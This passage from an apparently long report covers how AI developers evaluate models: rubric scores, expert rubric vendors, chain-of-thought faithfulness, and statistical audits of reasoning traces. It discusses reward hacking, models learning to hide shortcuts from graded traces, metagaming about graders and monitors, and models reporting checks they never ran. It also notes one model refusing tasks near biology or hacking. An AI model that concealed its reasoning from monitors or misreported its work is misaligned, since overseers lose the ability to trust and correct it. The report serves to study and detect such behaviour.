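The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different texts. An argument shown to the user is part of the product. A student learns from each step of a worked solution, and a lawyer may repeat a memo's reasoning in court, so a false step does harm even when the conclusion is right. Developers therefore have good reason to reward sound arguments in the text users see. Doing so makes that text somewhat weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, but a polished explanation was never strong evidence of that. The remaining danger is the reward hacking described in the previous section.

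The case for leaving the private trace ungraded is stronger, especially for agents, because a monitor may need to read the trace to stop a harmful action. The gains Sanders and colleagues report might justify an exception for a narrow mathematical model if people can check its answers and nobody uses its trace for oversight. With a general model, the developer would give up a safeguard to gain accuracy it could perhaps get another way.

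To reduce miracle steps, for example, a developer could use the answer-only probe to remove training problems whose answers the model can already produce without writing out any steps. Rewarding the final answer would then encourage recall much less. Mang and colleagues didn't try this.

Keeping the two texts apart takes care. The grader must not see the trace, but developers can easily expose it by mistake, as Google did. Because the same model writes both texts, habits it learns in the visible argument could also spread to the trace. And a developer who keeps traces for evaluation can still put pressure on them indirectly. If a team trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best-looking traces, it may be choosing the version that is best at hiding its faults. This pressure is much weaker than a reward on every trace, but it grows each time the team repeats the process.

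### Telling better reasoning from better-looking reasoning

For visible solutions, the most useful experiment would change the problems so that a remembered answer is wrong. Suppose a model trained on final answers solves 50% of familiar problems but only 30% when the numbers are changed. If rubric training improves its reasoning, its accuracy on the changed problems should rise well above 30%. If the training only teaches it to write convincing steps toward a remembered answer, its rubric scores will rise but its accuracy on the changed problems will stay near 30%.

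Mathematicians should also grade a sample of solutions without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote them. The sample has to include solutions with perfect rubric scores, which Mang and colleagues excluded from their count of miracle steps. Changing a step, as in the earlier faithfulness tests, would show whether the answer depends on the improved derivation.

Researchers could plant a shortcut that a program can detect from the output alone, much as the CHERRL team planted known biases. They would train several copies of a model with the same output reward and grade the private traces of only half. The graded copies should take the shortcut less often than the others if grading improves reasoning, but if it only improves appearances, they will take it just as often and mention it less. Google's accident resembles this experiment, but a proper version needs repeated runs and a count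 of the shortcuts in both groups.

It also needs a shortcut that nobody penalised during training. A model that has learned to leave one kind of hack out of its reasoning may still mention others, which limits the damage. If it also leaves out new kinds, the trace loses much of its value for finding problems nobody thought to look for.

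## Choosing evidence for a development decision

When a company decides whether to release a model, it usually has many scores for the model's answers but little evidence about the process behind those answers. The scores are enough for some decisions, but others require evidence that is harder to collect and that few companies publish.

### Rubric scores in current practice

Developers, their customers, and their data vendors all publish rubric scores. OpenAI includes HealthBench results in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests. According to Vellum, Astra scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional after an adjustment for length, compared with 60.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In Box's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sets a new bar for enterprise content intelligence*, Fable 5 scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79% on the software company's own weighted rubrics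 for office work.

The largest public collection for law and finance is *PRBench*, from the data company Scale AI. It contains 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria contributed by 182 professionals, with each criterion weighted from −10 to 10. One group of finance criteria, "process transparency and auditability", grades only the working shown in the answer, giving credit for formulas, steps or data that another professional could check. The researchers conclude that models often reach correct conclusions "through incomplete or opaque reasoning processes", but their scores support only the claim that answers often leave out the working.

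Scale AI keeps a public table of scores on the legal tasks, which now covers more than 60 models. These are some of them.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5 | 49.0 |
| o3 | 48.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available, yet it scores below o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and the table doesn't show why. Astra may be worse at legal questions, write shorter answers that meet fewer presence criteria, or answer in ways that the grader misjudges. The grader, o4-mini, is also a 2025 model. In the original validation, it agreed with experts about as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.603 against 0.589), but only on answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

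### What "expert-written" means

Developers buy many of their rubrics from specialist firms. In *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, people who work on rubrics said that refining one often takes ten hours or more. People in the data industry said that AI companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At ten hours each, 10,000 rubrics would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

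Firms such as Mercor find the people to do this. According to Contrary Research, every Mercor candidate has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent and may retake it up to three times. Some roles also require a written exercise with rubrics.

The word "expert" covers people with quite different qualifications. The legal contributors to PRBench had law degrees, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for people with a strong background in science or technology who are skilled at designing and evaluating tasks. They chose topics they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists in them.

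ResearchRubrics tests agents that search the web and write long reports. Its 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria took over 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per prompt, and three people worked on each prompt. When a model expanded the criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement between model graders and people fell by 19 to 22 points of macro-F1. Short examples in the human-written criteria raised agreement by 1 to 3 points. So a developer can't count on a model to turn a brief expert rubric into a better detailed one.

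The firms that write the tests can also have a commercial interest in the results. Scale's head of research told Dzieza and Field that the company hopes developers will use its evaluations to find their models' weaknesses and then buy the missing data from Scale. Meta took a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark models now top Scale's legal table. Although these ties aren't evidence that the scores are wrong, they are a good reason for a buyer to run a separate test, especially because a model trained on one firm's rubrics might learn that firm's habits.

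### Why developers grade only the output

The main attraction of grading by rubric is its low cost, since a cheap model can apply the same rubric to every new system. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how much expert time grading can take without a rubric. It covers 44 occupations, and its tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which, and each comparison took over an hour. The researchers collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, so every model required 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time.

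OpenAI trained an automated grader that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves, but it still recommends human comparison. The experts had to justify their choices, so the comparisons produced reasons as well as a ranking. For example, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and Claude Opus 4.1 mainly because it didn't follow instructions.

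Output grading also lets outsiders compare different companies' models. Anyone with ordinary access to a model can collect its answers, but developers often withhold the raw reasoning traces. They worry that competitors will train models on the traces, which also sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

Grading only the output leaves each system free to work in its own way. On GDPval tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. A rubric that required a particular sequence of steps might unfairly penalise the shortest run. But someone who sees only the finished work can't tell whether that run skipped a necessary check.

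Some commercial tools now evaluate more than an agent's final reply. In November 2026 Microsoft updated the rubric evaluators in Foundry, its platform for building AI agents. These can score a whole conversation as well as a single response, and separate built-in evaluators check how accurately an agent uses its tools. A new feature, still in preview, turns a reviewer's notes on a trace, the record of an agent's run, into a rubric for that case. If a reviewer notes that a refund reply left out the 30-day deadline, the developer can use the rubric to check whether the next version includes it.

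### What developers publish about faithfulness

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They rated all three companies "partial" on faithfulness. That rating typically means that a company tested only one field or used only one method, reported the results in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave only a summary.

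AI developers differ considerably in what they publish about the faithfulness of their models' reasoning. Anthropic publishes scores for "unfaithful thinking" from an automated audit. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's. Google has published research on the subject, but its safety reports don't systematically include faithfulness tests.

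Davies and Bearman recommend several tests because each one detects a different problem. They argue that full reporting is feasible because at least one company already reports each of the five kinds of information they looked for, although the reporting on faithfulness is only partial.

All three companies got a full mark for reporting how much better a monitor performs when it can read the trace. That comparison helps a developer decide whether to use traces to catch harmful behaviour. But traces that help a monitor catch many harmful actions can still be a poor guide to how the model reached a diagnosis.

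### Matching the evidence to the decision

The evidence a developer needs depends on what it wants to claim. The table lists the minimum evidence that would support each of four common decisions.

| Decision | Least evidence | Usual overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking two versions | Answers to the same new prompts, one validated grader, and the uncertainty of the difference | The better-scoring version reasons better |
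| Release for a familiar task | New cases from real use, known outcomes or expert grading, and a separate count of serious errors | The model can do the profession's work |
| Use on unfamiliar cases | Tests with changed or missing evidence, cases from a new source, and a way to catch failures in use | A high average will carry over |
| Trusting research conclusions | A check of the sources, a log of what the agent ran, and a repeat of the result | A well-argued report is correct |

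Ranking two versions needs no evidence about the process, because the developer only wants to know which one gives better answers. It does need enough prompts. Suppose the new version leads by 2 points on 400 prompts, and the difference between the versions has a standard deviation of 25 points from prompt to prompt. The 95% interval for the lead is

$$2 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{25}{\sqrt{400}} \approx 2 \pm 2.5$$

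so the new version could be slightly worse. With 1,600 prompts, the interval would be 0.8 to 3.2. A lead of 4 points, like the one Box found, would be convincing on 400 prompts but not on 100.

One overall score can also hide a choice that the developer should make deliberately. Artificial Analysis rated Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 almost equally on a test of office work, at 1,694 and 1,685. On the usual scale for such ratings, Fable 5.1 would win about 51% of comparisons. But it was ahead on analysis and behind on presentation, so a law firm might prefer Fable 5.1 and a design agency might prefer Opus 5. A comparison would also favour a model that had trained on the rubric if the other model had not.

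For a familiar task, the test cases should look like the requests people send. GDPval gives the model the full context, but in real work it often takes effort to find out what someone wants, and the models did worse when the researchers supplied less context. The developer should also separate essential criteria from optional ones, as Sharma and colleagues do. Suppose the essential criteria carry 60 points and the optional ones 40. A model that meets every essential criterion and no optional ones scores 60% and might be ready for release. A model that meets every optional criterion but earns only 20 of the 60 essential points also scores 60%, but it clearly isn't ready.

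A hospital that wants to use the chest-pain model on unfamiliar cases, such as patients with ordinary-sounding pain, needs results on those patients, including some whose records lack an important measurement. It also needs results from the altered-evidence test described in the section on faithfulness. Nobody can think of every difference to test, so a doctor should check every answer at first, and the hospital should decide in advance which failures would end the trial.

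Research conclusions are the hardest to judge from the output, because the reader usually wants to rely on one particular claim. Sharma and colleagues report that Google's research agent produced 111 citations with 81% accuracy, or about 21 faulty citations, and Perplexity's produced 31 with 90% accuracy, or about 3 faulty ones. Both systems are from 2025, but even with newer ones, someone has to open the source behind the claim the reader wants to rely on.

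When an agent analyses data, the reader also needs to know what it tried. If it runs ten independent analyses on data that contain no real effect, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test for significance is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

If a model runs ten analyses and reports only the one that succeeded, the report may look excellent to a grader. Software records all ten in the tool log, so the reader doesn't have to trust the model's account of its own work. Repeating the successful analysis on new data would then show whether the effect is real. Whether the project was worth doing is a separate question, and even the researchers in TASTE often disagreed on such questions.

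### Auditing the traces of high-scoring answers

A developer that wants to claim that the model's high-scoring answers seldom come from an unsound process can check a random sample of their traces. The reviewers first need to agree on what counts as unsound, such as ignoring a result that contradicts the conclusion, taking the answer from a hint, or reporting a check that the log shows the model never ran. They should also look for what OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it.

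The reviewers read 60 traces and find nothing unsound. If a share $p$ of all high-scoring answers had an unsound process, and the reviewers noticed every case, the chance of 60 clean traces would be $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

So the audit is compatible with nearly one unsound process in 20.

Real reviewers miss things, especially when the answer looks right. The developer should therefore plant known faults in some extra traces with good answers and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 60%, the bound rises to

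$$\frac{4.9\%}{0.6} \approx 8\%$$

The 60% catch rate is an estimate. If the reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted faults, their true rate could be as low as 39%, and the bound would be about 12%. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

If reviewers found one unsound trace among the 60, the bound would rise from 8% to about 13%. Reviewers who catch 60% of faults would have to check about 500 traces and find no faults to lower the bound to 1%.

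All of these figures depend on unsound processes leaving some sign in the trace, but an unfaithful trace may contain none. If a share $v$ of unsound processes leaves a visible sign, the bound is 8% divided by $v$.

| Share that leaves a visible sign | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| All | 8% |
| Half | 16% |
| A tenth | 81% |
| None | No bound |

Nobody knows $v$ for any current model, and a cue test gives some idea of it for only one kind of influence. The problem may be getting worse. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing out any reasoning.

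The developer can get a second bound that doesn't depend on the trace by changing an important piece of evidence in 60 randomly chosen cases and rerunning the model. If the answer changes as it should in all 60, the developer can conclude with the same level of confidence that the model fails this test in at most 4.9% of such cases. This bound covers only the kind of evidence the developer changed, so it complements the audit but can't replace it.

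### A model report of a rubric result

A report should state which system produced the answers. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 often refused tasks close to biology or hacking, so the testers let older Claude models answer instead. When they counted those tasks as failures, the score fell from 85.0% to 79.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but only from 55.3% to 54.3% on a legal research test. Reports also need a date and a version because developers sometimes correct their figures. For example, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench values on 22 September 2026.

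The report below is an invented example for a model that answers hospital pharmacists' questions.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2 with access to the hospital's drug reference; no other model stepped in |
| What we graded | The final answers to 400 new questions from pharmacists at one hospital, one answer each |
| Rubric | Six hospital pharmacists wrote it and two others checked it before grading began; a quarter of the weight is on avoiding faults |
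| Grader | A model from another developer, which judged one criterion per call and saw no traces |
| Agreement with experts | Kappa of 0.61 between grader and pharmacists, and 0.64 between pharmacists; 0.48 between grader and pharmacists on reasoning criteria |
| Result | Average score of 81%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 83% |
| Serious errors | Pharmacists read every answer and found two; the 95% upper bound is 1.6% |
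| Use in training | We did not train on these questions or this rubric, or use the scores to choose this version; we did train on other rubrics from the same firm |
| Process checks | Reviewers who catch 60% of planted faults found none in 60 traces of high-scoring answers; the upper bound is 8% if every unsound process leaves a visible sign |
| What we do not claim | That the model reasons as a pharmacist does, that its explanations show how it reached its answers, that it will do as well at other hospitals, or that patients benefit |

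The 81% applies only to version 3.2. If the developer trains a later version on this rubric, that version needs a new test that doesn't depend on the rubric.
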